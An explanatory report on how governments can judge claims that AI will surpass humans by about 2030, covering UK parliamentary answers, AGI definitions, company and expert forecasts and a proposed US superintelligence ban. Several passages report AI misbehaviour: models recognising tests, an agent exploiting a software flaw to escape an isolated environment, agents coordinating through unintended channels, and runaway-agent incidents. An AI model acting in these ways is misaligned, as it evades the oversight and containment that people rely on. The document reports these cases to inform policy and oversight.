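# How governments can assess claims that AI will surpass human intelligence within four years

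## The claims and what governments are asked to judge

The House of Lords Library defines artificial intelligence (AI) broadly, as the ability of computer systems to do tasks that normally need human intelligence. Human-level AI does as well as people across most intellectual work. Companies and forecasters usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they define it in different ways. Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Some company leaders and researchers say that AI may reach one of these levels by about 2030. Governments have to decide how much weight to give such claims before anyone can know whether they are true.

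On 3 February 2026, in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, the Labour peer Baroness Berger asked what assessment ministers had made of when superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect the country. Lord Leong replied for the government that there was considerable debate, and that "some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030". He did not name the experts or say whether the government agreed with them. Berger took this to mean that superintelligence was "expected to emerge" within a couple of years, a stronger claim than Leong had made. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, later said that most experts put AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", but he named no experts either. Another Conservative, Lord Markham, wanted the country's best minds to produce a forecast like those the entrepreneur Elon Musk gives, and asked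 when the House would see it. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings, Leong responded by citing £2 billion for AI projects and £500 million for a unit that supports British AI businesses.

Lord Tarassenko, a peer who sits with no party, asked for a working group of experts on the impact of faster progress towards superintelligence. Leong pointed instead to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, which had run more than 30 tests on leading models in the previous couple of months. Such tests don't cover the future models Tarassenko had asked about.

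Ministers had been giving much the same written reply for months. On 3 December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told an MP who had asked about monitoring and regulation that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". He ended with a promise of further steps "where required" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation*, 2025). Two weeks later Baroness Lloyd of Effra sent the same two paragraphs, without the promise, to a peer who had asked about risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She had already used the two opening sentences, in reverse order, to answer a question about national security on 7 November (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*,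 2025). Narayan used them again on 21 January 2026, leaving out superintelligence, to answer a question about safety mechanisms for AGI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, 2026). Ministers could use the wording to answer four different questions because it commits the government to neither a date nor a probability.

The oral answers were less uniform. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government told the Lords on 26 January that people still debated how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable". Eight days later, Leong cited experts who thought it possible that AI would pass human abilities by 2030. Both remarks describe the debate fairly, but they leave the government's own view unclear.

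The nearest thing to an official forecast is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science wrote with AISI and Narayan's department and published in June. It describes three paths for AI by 2030: outperforming humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matching most humans at most of them, or outperforming experts at virtually all of them. *AI Scenarios 2030* does not estimate how likely each scenario is, and it is marked as not being a statement of government policy. It argues that more data or calculation will not settle the matter under deep uncertainty, so it is better to test policies against several futures. That is a fair reason for using scenarios, but users have to supply the missing probabilities themselves. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the work, it treated high AI capability as given and kept only the three scenarios, out of five, that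 assume it. It therefore chose not to test slow progress, without an official estimate of how likely that was.

The government's tone has changed since. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and that month Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported on the disbanding of the department that had written the standard answers. In a Foreign Office answer of 28 September on the dangers of superintelligence, *Artificial Intelligence* (UK Parliament, 2026), Lord Wood of Anfield dropped the old sentence and wrote of "rapidly advancing capabilities" and serious risks. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build themselves without human control. He drew on a letter from AISI, quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,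 calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), in which staff wrote "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. That judgement comes with a degree of confidence, but it concerns oversight, and there is still no date or probability for human-level AI or superintelligence.

The UK government has already taken a position on banning superintelligence. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban, and the government told them that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

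### Who makes such claims

The Government Office for Science cites a 2025 text by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for the claim that the leading companies know how to build AGI. In the week of the Lords exchange, Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, forecast a world in which robots outnumber people and people work a few hours a week. This is Markham's paraphrase, and it gives no year. A government could not judge either statement right or wrong in 2030.

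Staff at AI companies have made more specific claims. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic after four months, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that several current Anthropic employees backed him and dozens of members of Congress called for action.

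The best-known outside forecaster to address legislators this year is Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. He resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and now leads a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. On 30 September he testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to build systems that are better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. He told the senators that the companies plan to automate AI research itself. He guessed that they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028.

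That number is the chance that AI will do the whole research process at an AI company. Superintelligence would be a further step, which depends on how much the automated research speeds things up. Kokotajlo also called the number a personal guess and did not derive it in his five-minute talk. His group sharply shortened its forecasts in November. He spent most of the talk on why outsiders might fail to notice trouble. He argued that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will soon reveal little about behaviour elsewhere. Models' written reasoning, which researchers have been able to read for signs of bad intentions, is becoming less useful, and models are getting better at the kind of hacking that could hide evidence.

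He asked the senators for much more openness from the companies, and complained that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents with runaway AI agents, in six days on site. He also wanted the companies to move computing power away from automating research. He said they use around half of it for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

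Sceptics give different reasons for their view. Ranger relied on what he said most experts predict. A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon was wrong and added that people who present extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. That last point is a judgement about the people presenting predictions, and the Democrat could have made it even if Coxon's prediction were sound.

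In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam accepts critics' more technical objection that current models need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent and learn only superficially after training. If intelligence means turning experience into competence efficiently, he writes, they lag far behind people. He is still alarmed, because a system that learns inefficiently may become very good at achieving its goals in the world. Much of the disagreement over dates is about whether human-level AI requires efficient, continual learning. People who think it does expect to wait for new methods, while those who think more data and computing power can make up for its absence expect the present methods to be enough.

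### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Most are large language models. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, each time it predicts badly. This stage, called pre-training, takes vast amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. The Government Office for Science quotes an estimate that the compute used in training has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010.

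Until mid-2024, according to the same office, larger pre-training runs drove most of the progress. Since then the biggest gains have come from what developers do after pre-training, particularly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives feedback and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Developers have also trained models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, which improves the answers but uses more compute each time the model runs. Such a model becomes an agent when developers connect it to software tools and let it work by itself.

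Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and parts of mathematics. AI abilities therefore tend to advance first in those fields, and a government that looks only at them will overestimate AI's abilities in others. Testing has the same bias, because the tasks that are easiest to score are also the easiest to include in a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are the usual form of test and let testers compare models with each other or with people. Testers also give agents long assignments in closed-off computer environments and watch what they do.

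As of December 2026, frontier models work as agents for hours or days on a single task with little human help. Kokotajlo told the Senate that they write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. They also repair research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November. METR found that by February the leading models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, up from about four minutes in March 2024. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cybersecurity task that models can complete reliably had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well above that trend. He also said that in tests over the summer, one agent used a previously unknown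 software flaw to break out of an isolated environment, and in another case hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through unintended channels. But robots lag behind software, and people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Models do not keep learning from their work as an employee does, they still make things up, and a model that beats experts at one task can fail at another that looks no harder.

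### Three questions inside one claim

The claim that AI will surpass human intelligence within four years answers three questions at once: what systems can do now, how fast that is changing, and what would follow if the change continued. People who argue about the claim are often answering different questions. In the Lords, Berger asked about superintelligence, but Ranger gave a date for AGI, which is a lower bar. Leong's experts thought 2030 was possible, whereas Ranger's predicted a date, so the ten to fifteen years between them do not measure how far they disagree. Musk's forecast was about the economy, and Kokotajlo's 50% is about research in one industry. An average of these figures would be meaningless because they describe different things.

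Governments can observe for themselves what AI can do now, though Kokotajlo and Selsam warn about models that know they are being tested. Governments have to infer the speed of change. The Government Office for Science thinks AGI could come well after 2030 if the design underlying current models has fundamental limits. It thinks AGI could come sooner if giving models more compute when they are used keeps improving results, or if skill at easily checked tasks carries over to tasks that are harder to check. AI's contribution to research complicates any projection, because better AI can do more research, which can produce better AI. The AI Security Institute calls the fully automated version of this loop recursive self-improvement. Its staff are uncertain how far and how fast the process would go, and they see reasons for a slowdown as well as an acceleration.

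The consequences of AI depend on how employers and governments use it, as well as on its ability. In two of the government scenarios, AI reaches the same level by 2030, roughly that of an average person at most cognitive tasks. In one, people stay involved in most work and the economy booms. In the other, firms push them out and much of the profit goes abroad. The authors also advise policymakers not to fixate on the AGI threshold, since AI could transform society well before reaching it.

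This helps to sort out which decisions need a forecast. Narayan's statement included £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents with AI agents, and what models can already do is reason enough for that. The case for banning superintelligence soon leans much more heavily on the other two questions, and there a minister who can offer only "considerable debate" has little to decide with. An assessment that would serve better goes through these steps:

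1. Write the claim down with a date, and say which people AI is to match, at which tasks and how reliably.
2. Find out who is making it, what they stand to gain and what evidence they have seen.
3. Measure present systems on the tasks in the claim.
4. Project the trends to the date, and list what could bend them.
5. Estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research.
6. Collect forecasts from people who disagree, and weigh them by method and track record.
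7. Obtain the evidence that only the companies hold, and have assessors examine it who do not depend on them.
8. Write a judgement with probabilities, and name in advance the findings that would change it.

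## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Lord Leong told peers that AI "could exceed human capabilities by 2030", but he left out almost everything needed to test the claim. If, at the end of 2030, AI diagnoses illness better than any doctor but no hospital trusts it to run a ward, a believer and a sceptic could both claim to have been right. The word "could" also means that the experts Leong cited would not be proved wrong even if AI had made no progress at all.

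To state a claim that could be proved wrong, an official has to settle eight points. The first is the system, which might be a single model or a team of agents with software tools, and might be on sale or running only inside a company. The second is whom to compare it with, since a typical worker, an expert and the best expert alive set very different standards. The third is a list of tasks, or a rule for drawing one up, that specifies whether physical work counts.

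Reliability and cost are easy to forget. If an AI gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). So it can look expert at every step and still be unreliable at the whole job. If an AI matches a lawyer's ability but costs ten times her fee, her clients have no reason to switch.

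The claim also needs an exact date, a probability and an independent judge. "By 2030" can mean the start or the end of the year, so the claim should specify which. It should also give a probability instead of saying "could". A single outcome can't refute a forecast of 30%, but officials can measure a forecaster's accuracy across many numerical forecasts. The judge must not be one of the companies or their critics, because both have a stake in the answer.

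### What the main definitions would count as success

None of the usual definitions settles all eight points. OpenAI's 2018 charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarks that a contract that depends on AGI needs a more concrete definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, adds that the wording leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Officials could get different answers depending on whether they counted jobs, hours or wages.

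Much paid work also requires physical labour, so software alone might never meet the charter's definition. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* avoids this problem by counting only cognitive work, and puts AGI plausibly between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. The definition can also become harder to meet as AI improves. Once AI does a task cheaply, the price of the task falls, and its share of the economy may fall too. "Economically valuable work" then increasingly means the work AI still can't do. Officials can prevent this by fixing the list of work in a base year.

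Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. A review by Sarma and colleagues defines it in two ways. In one, machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In the other, they outperform humans at every task. A machine that can do accounting but not plumbing might meet the first definition, but it would fail the second because people would still be better at one task. Yet the review attaches the same survey result to both definitions. Language models drafted most of the review's text and the researchers checked it, but people also make this mistake when writing without AI. Anyone who quotes a date from a survey should also quote the question that was asked.

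Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for rating AI in 2023. METR describes five levels, from "Emerging", which matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms all skilled people. ChatGPT and Gemini started at the bottom level because they were below the median skilled person in most domains. The scale lets officials report progress without waiting for AI to cross a single major threshold, and it specifies which people AI is compared with. But a model that beats experts at mathematics and does worse than novices elsewhere fits several levels at once. To assign it one level, somebody still has to decide which domains count and how many make up "most".

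*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to offering a way to measure AGI. It defines an AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in the range and skill of its thinking. It divides this ability into ten components, such as acquired knowledge and perception, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition. Each component is worth 10% of the score and is tested by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe deficits in long-term memory storage. The published scores stop at GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so a minister who quotes 57% today is describing an old model.

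The weakest part of the scheme is that it weights all ten components equally. An AI with full marks in nine components and no long-term memory would score 90%, the same as an AI with 90% in all ten. The second might make a good colleague, but the first couldn't retain what it learned from one day to the next. A score of 57% also doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work, since the remaining points may be the hardest to get. Even a score of 100% would leave open whether AI could do the job of a surgeon or a tax lawyer, because the scheme compares AI with a well-educated adult, not a specialist.

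A deeper objection to any single score is that AI abilities don't go together the way people's mental abilities tend to. Someone who does well on one kind of test usually does well on others, so a short test can be enough to learn a good deal about a person. Sarma and colleagues call AI abilities jagged, meaning exceptional in some domains and weak in others, and think they may stay that way rather than even out into general competence.

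If so, there may be no single day on which AI passes human intelligence. AI would pass people at different tasks on different dates, and the definition determines which date counts. If AI only has to beat people at one task, that date passed long ago, when pocket calculators became better than people at arithmetic. If it has to beat them at most tasks, the date is near the middle of the range, and if at every task, the date depends on the task that is hardest for AI. Two people could agree on the date for every task and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they define it differently.

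Policymakers and security specialists who met in January 2026 agreed that the concept of AGI is contested and that the risks don't depend on one milestone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026). Sarma and colleagues also warn that an AI could be dangerous in hacking or biology without meeting any definition of AGI. That is a good reason to write separate claims about those abilities, but it doesn't help a minister who has to answer a question about AGI.

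### Why two dates decades apart can both be right

Even people who share a definition may be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once a system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include it. Society changes when the effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

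The stages can be far apart. Productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories switched to electricity. AI may spread faster, because companies can distribute software almost instantly and very capable AI might help organise its own deployment. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a factory or a hospital around AI, so that growth is weak evidence of when productivity will rise.

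Different departments need forecasts of different stages of AI progress. A security ministry has to act on capability, because one dangerous system in one laboratory may be enough to cause harm. An education or employment ministry can wait for signs in the labour market, so it has more time to observe and adjust. It could reasonably act years after a security ministry that accepts the same forecast.

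Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the event is worded. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour, which sounds like a similar event. The first estimate had moved 13 years since the previous year's survey, when it was 2060. The 69-year gap between the two 2023 answers is more than five times that change.

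Sarma and colleagues say in their summary that full automation would come later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. Their methods chapter instead treats the gap as a framing effect, in which people answer differently when the same thing is described in different words. Framing probably explains much of the gap. A machine that outperformed people at every task should be able to do every job, and it is hard to see why employers would then need another 69 years. Officials who see only one of the two dates will think researchers expect AGI either within a working lifetime (2047) or in their grandchildren's time (2116).

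Definitions also affect what people recommend. The same review describes war games held in 2024 in which participants' advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Two definitions with consequences

The definition of AGI had financial consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it "pre-AGI" technologies, and for years their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to press reports from December 2024, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison has traced what became of the clause.

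An accountant could help check an earnings threshold, but earnings are the wrong measure of human-level intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a system that excels at one lucrative task, or nothing from a true human-level system because of a price war.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged.

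Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the news site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is their interpretation of the new wording, but a contract with fixed dates seems to have little use for a definition of AGI. Both companies had lawyers and access to the technology that no government has, and they still settled on fixed dates. Governments can sometimes do the same by setting a date to review a policy instead of waiting for someone to declare AGI.

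A criminal law needs a test for what it bans, and a date alone can't provide one. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced covered systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Dropping "match" raises the threshold, but it is still close to what OpenAI's charter calls AGI and well below what most people mean by superintelligence. Neither version makes clear which humans the systems should be compared with.

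The bill also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, because only the catastrophe itself would be conclusive. The sponsors therefore added "precursor" traits to catch dangerous systems earlier. Del Schlangen explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of them. The six include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying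 its own functions.

Schlangen objects that the sponsors, in announcing the bill, described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research. By that description, the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill needs thresholds even if the sponsors intend to stop some present systems because a ban that waits for superintelligence to appear would come too late. A model that bluffs in a card game deceives humans, and one that explains school chemistry gives some help to a would-be weapon maker, though no more than a textbook does. Like the claim about 2030, the bill needs to specify how well and how often a model must show each trait, and compared with whom or what. These details matter more for the bill because its penalties reach 20 years in prison and apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

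Two parts of the bill are easier to apply. It assigns the judgment to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence with a board of expert advisers, and it sets a numerical threshold for its temporary pause on advanced AI, which covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Sarma and colleagues consider such limits attractive because outsiders can observe training compute relatively easily, but also crude. The same amount of compute can produce very different abilities, developers can design their training to stay just under the limit, and companies often keep the figures private.

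The bill has not become law. When the sponsors introduced it, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Rewriting the 2030 claim

An official could turn Leong's sentence into three claims, each harder to meet than the last. The claims below are all about whether a capability exists, not whether employers use it. They share a deadline of 31 December 2030 and a cost limit of £500 for each day a person would need to do the same work. Another department might choose different numbers, but it has to do so before seeing any results.

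*At least one AI system will do the computer-based work of 15 out of 20 common occupations as well as a typical worker.* The Office for National Statistics would choose the occupations at random from those with the most desk workers in 2026. Employers would supply real assignments that take between a day and a week and that no AI developer has seen. The AI and a group of workers with average experience would do the same assignments, and people in the occupation would mark the results without knowing who produced them. The AI would pass in an occupation if the markers rated its work at least as good as the workers' in at least half of the assignments, and found serious errors to be no more common in it. The AI Security Institute could run the systems, but a panel of practitioners appointed by the Office for National Statistics should decide whether the claim has been met.

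*At least one AI system will do better than experts in 18 of those occupations and in ten fields of research.* Here the AI competes with people their professional bodies rank in the top tenth. The rule on errors still applies, and the markers have to prefer the AI's work more than half the time. The organisers keep the short assignments and add some that last three months and require the AI to learn how an unfamiliar organisation works. They add these because short tasks can hide the kind of memory problem that Hendrycks and colleagues found. The assessors would have to start by September 2030 to finish on time. Professional bodies would choose the judges for the occupations, and a scientific academy such as the Royal Society would choose them for research. No judge could work for an AI company or hold shares in one.

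*At least one AI system will clearly outperform the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks.* This is a claim of superintelligence, which no fixed list of tasks can establish. Markers may also fail to recognise work that is better than their own. A system would first have to pass the expert test, then compete against the best people the organisers could recruit on tasks where the result shows who did better: proofs that a computer can check, predictions of the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, and designs that engineers can build and test. Sceptics would have six months to nominate 100 more tasks at which they thought people would still win, and the claim would fail if people won more than five of them. Sceptics and believers would name equal numbers of members to an international panel of judges.

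Any system that met one of these claims would also meet the easier ones, so an adviser's probabilities shouldn't rise as the claims get harder. Giving the expert claim 30% and superintelligence 40% would be a mistake, however AI develops.

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting websites have to set narrow conditions so that someone can settle the question, and that narrow conditions are easier to meet, which probably makes the sites' forecast dates for AGI too early. The claim about typical workers has the same weakness. An AI could meet it and still be unable to manage a team or hold down a job for a year, so a minister who announced the result as "AI matches humans" would be overstating it.

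The judges also need access to the best models. If a company keeps its best model to itself, they can't tell whether the claim has come true, and they should record it as unresolved rather than false.

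## Examining who makes the claim and on what evidence

A precise claim can still be a guess. Before paying for any tests, an official can learn a good deal by putting five questions to whoever made it:

1. What is the evidence, and is it a measurement, a trend or a personal judgement?
2. Who outside your organisation has examined it?
3. What finding, by what date, would change your mind?
4. What did you predict before, and did it happen?
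5. What do you gain if the government believes you?

Good answers to the first two questions can make the fifth almost irrelevant, because a sound measurement stays sound whoever profits from it. The third helps identify claims that no result could count against. Answering the fourth requires predictions that somebody wrote down at the time. One or two correct predictions prove little, because only scoring many forecasts can show skill. Sceptics should have to answer the same questions, since "AI will not match people by 2030" is also a forecast.

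### The European Commission's "already next year"

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, called for the EU's next long-term budget to be more flexible, because officials had committed 90% of the current one in advance. She used AI to show how fast plans go out of date. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen (2025) said that during the last negotiations "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She went on, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Her argument didn't depend on that date, because in the next sentence she called it impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, and that uncertainty was reason enough for flexibility.

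She gave no source. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the sentence and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its departments' professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people. Three run companies that profit from high expectations of AI: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

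That is weak evidence, because outsiders can't check "professional knowledge" and the reputations of four eminent people are no substitute for a measurement. The four may not have agreed on a date either. Reuters had reported in March 2024 that Huang thought AI might pass any human test within five years, which would be by 2029.

The ICCL then noticed that at least one link in the Commission's reply came from ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson answered that staff use AI every day but "there is always human oversight". An official may have used the chatbot only to find a familiar page again. But somebody may also have compiled the list after the request arrived, in which case it would be little evidence of what the speechwriters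 had read in May.

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists in Europe and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Within a week it had more than 200 signatures. The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the sentence, examine companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. They called the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", in a passage reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). In the sentence listing her sources, they named the three executives but left out Bengio, the only person on the Commission's list who had no AI company to promote. Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025) reports that they also warned that relying on executives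 weakens the Commission's ability to regulate their companies.

The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," a spokesperson said in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, adding that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. That position is much easier to defend than von der Leyen's original statement, which gave a year and used the word "expect".

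Others strengthened von der Leyen's claim when they repeated it, as Baroness Berger did with Lord Leong's. Von der Leyen said that AI would "approach" human reasoning. MLex's summary reported this as a claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning, and Combs's headline changed the subject to superintelligence. A post on the forum LessWrong, *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, suggested more charitably that she was moving towards earlier dates because experts had, and wasn't trying to make a prediction.

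The "next year" of the speech is now nearly over, and whether she was right depends on what she meant by human reasoning. If she meant solving hard problems whose answers can be checked, AI now does this better than most people and has proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades. If she meant human-level AI, no publicly known system has reached that level, since models remain unreliable and don't learn on the job. The word "approach" fits the first reading better, and on that reading her prediction has held up well.

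The scientists were still right about the sourcing, since a poorly sourced forecast can turn out to be correct by chance. In May 2025 the Commission could not tell whether its sentence was true or how likely it was, and it named no finding that would have led it to drop the date. When critics objected, it had no measurements to show them, so it backed away from the date shortly before the date began to look more plausible.

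Some of the criticism overstated the lack of evidence. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that the signatories stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. But METR had reported in March 2025 that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. This finding covered only one kind of work and could not establish a date for human reasoning in general, but it was more than marketing. The Commission could have said that several company heads and one leading academic expected human-level AI soon, that surveys of researchers put it decades away, and that its own staff had checked neither view. That statement would have been true and would have supported a flexible budget just as well.

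### Anthropic's forecast to the US government

Eleven weeks before the speech, Anthropic answered a White House request for ideas on a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) listed the abilities it was predicting, which company heads rarely do. "Powerful AI", its preferred term, would have all four abilities in the table below.

It is harder to establish how firmly Anthropic made its prediction. In October 2024, Amodei had written in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In the introduction to its submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On the next page, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a web summary of the same submission, it cited Amodei's essay when stating that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge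 in late 2026 or early 2027". The "could" version has the same flaw as Leong's sentence, while the web version will prove right or wrong within months. An official should ask the company which version it stands by and record the answer.

| Ability Anthropic listed | Early December 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering | Partly met | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and found new algorithms. It has no comparable record across biology and engineering, and people still choose most research questions. |
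| Use of every interface open to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet | Met as worded | AI agents can work through all of these channels. Anthropic set no standard of reliability. |
| Independent work on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification like a very capable employee | Partly met | Agents work for hours or days with little help. They don't learn on the job as an employee does, and they finish METR's 12-hour software tasks only about half the time. |
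| Control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | Partly met | Models have run laboratory experiments through automated equipment. Robots still lag well behind software. |

Two of these marks are open to argument. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, computer science or engineering, so assessors have to decide what the equivalent would be. In biology, the best case for a higher mark is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won two of its makers a share of the 2024 chemistry prize. But AlphaFold is a specialised tool, and people chose the problem it solves. For digital interfaces, Anthropic had released a trial version of mouse and keyboard control in October 2024, five months before the submission. Because the submission didn't state how reliable this ability had to be, the prediction may already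 have been partly met when it was made.

No publicly known system has all four abilities at the level described, so the forecast hasn't come true, but its deadline of early 2027 hasn't passed. Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell, and a government without legal powers to demand evidence can't rule out that one of those models already qualifies. Still, METR's equivalent figure for Anthropic's best model in March 2025 was about one hour. An official who dismissed the submission then as a sales pitch would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

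Anthropic gave weak evidence for its predicted date, referring to "current research trajectories" and citing its own chief executive's essay. The same submission gave better evidence for a warning about the present, that Anthropic's newest model had become more capable of helping with parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic wrote that exercises with the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security had confirmed what it found in its own tests. Outsiders had therefore seen the evidence for this danger, but not the evidence for the date.

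### Old predictions and old official checks

Researchers made confident forecasts of human-level AI before the companies that now make them existed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs and later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, which is a good reason for governments to ask the people who make such claims for their own words.

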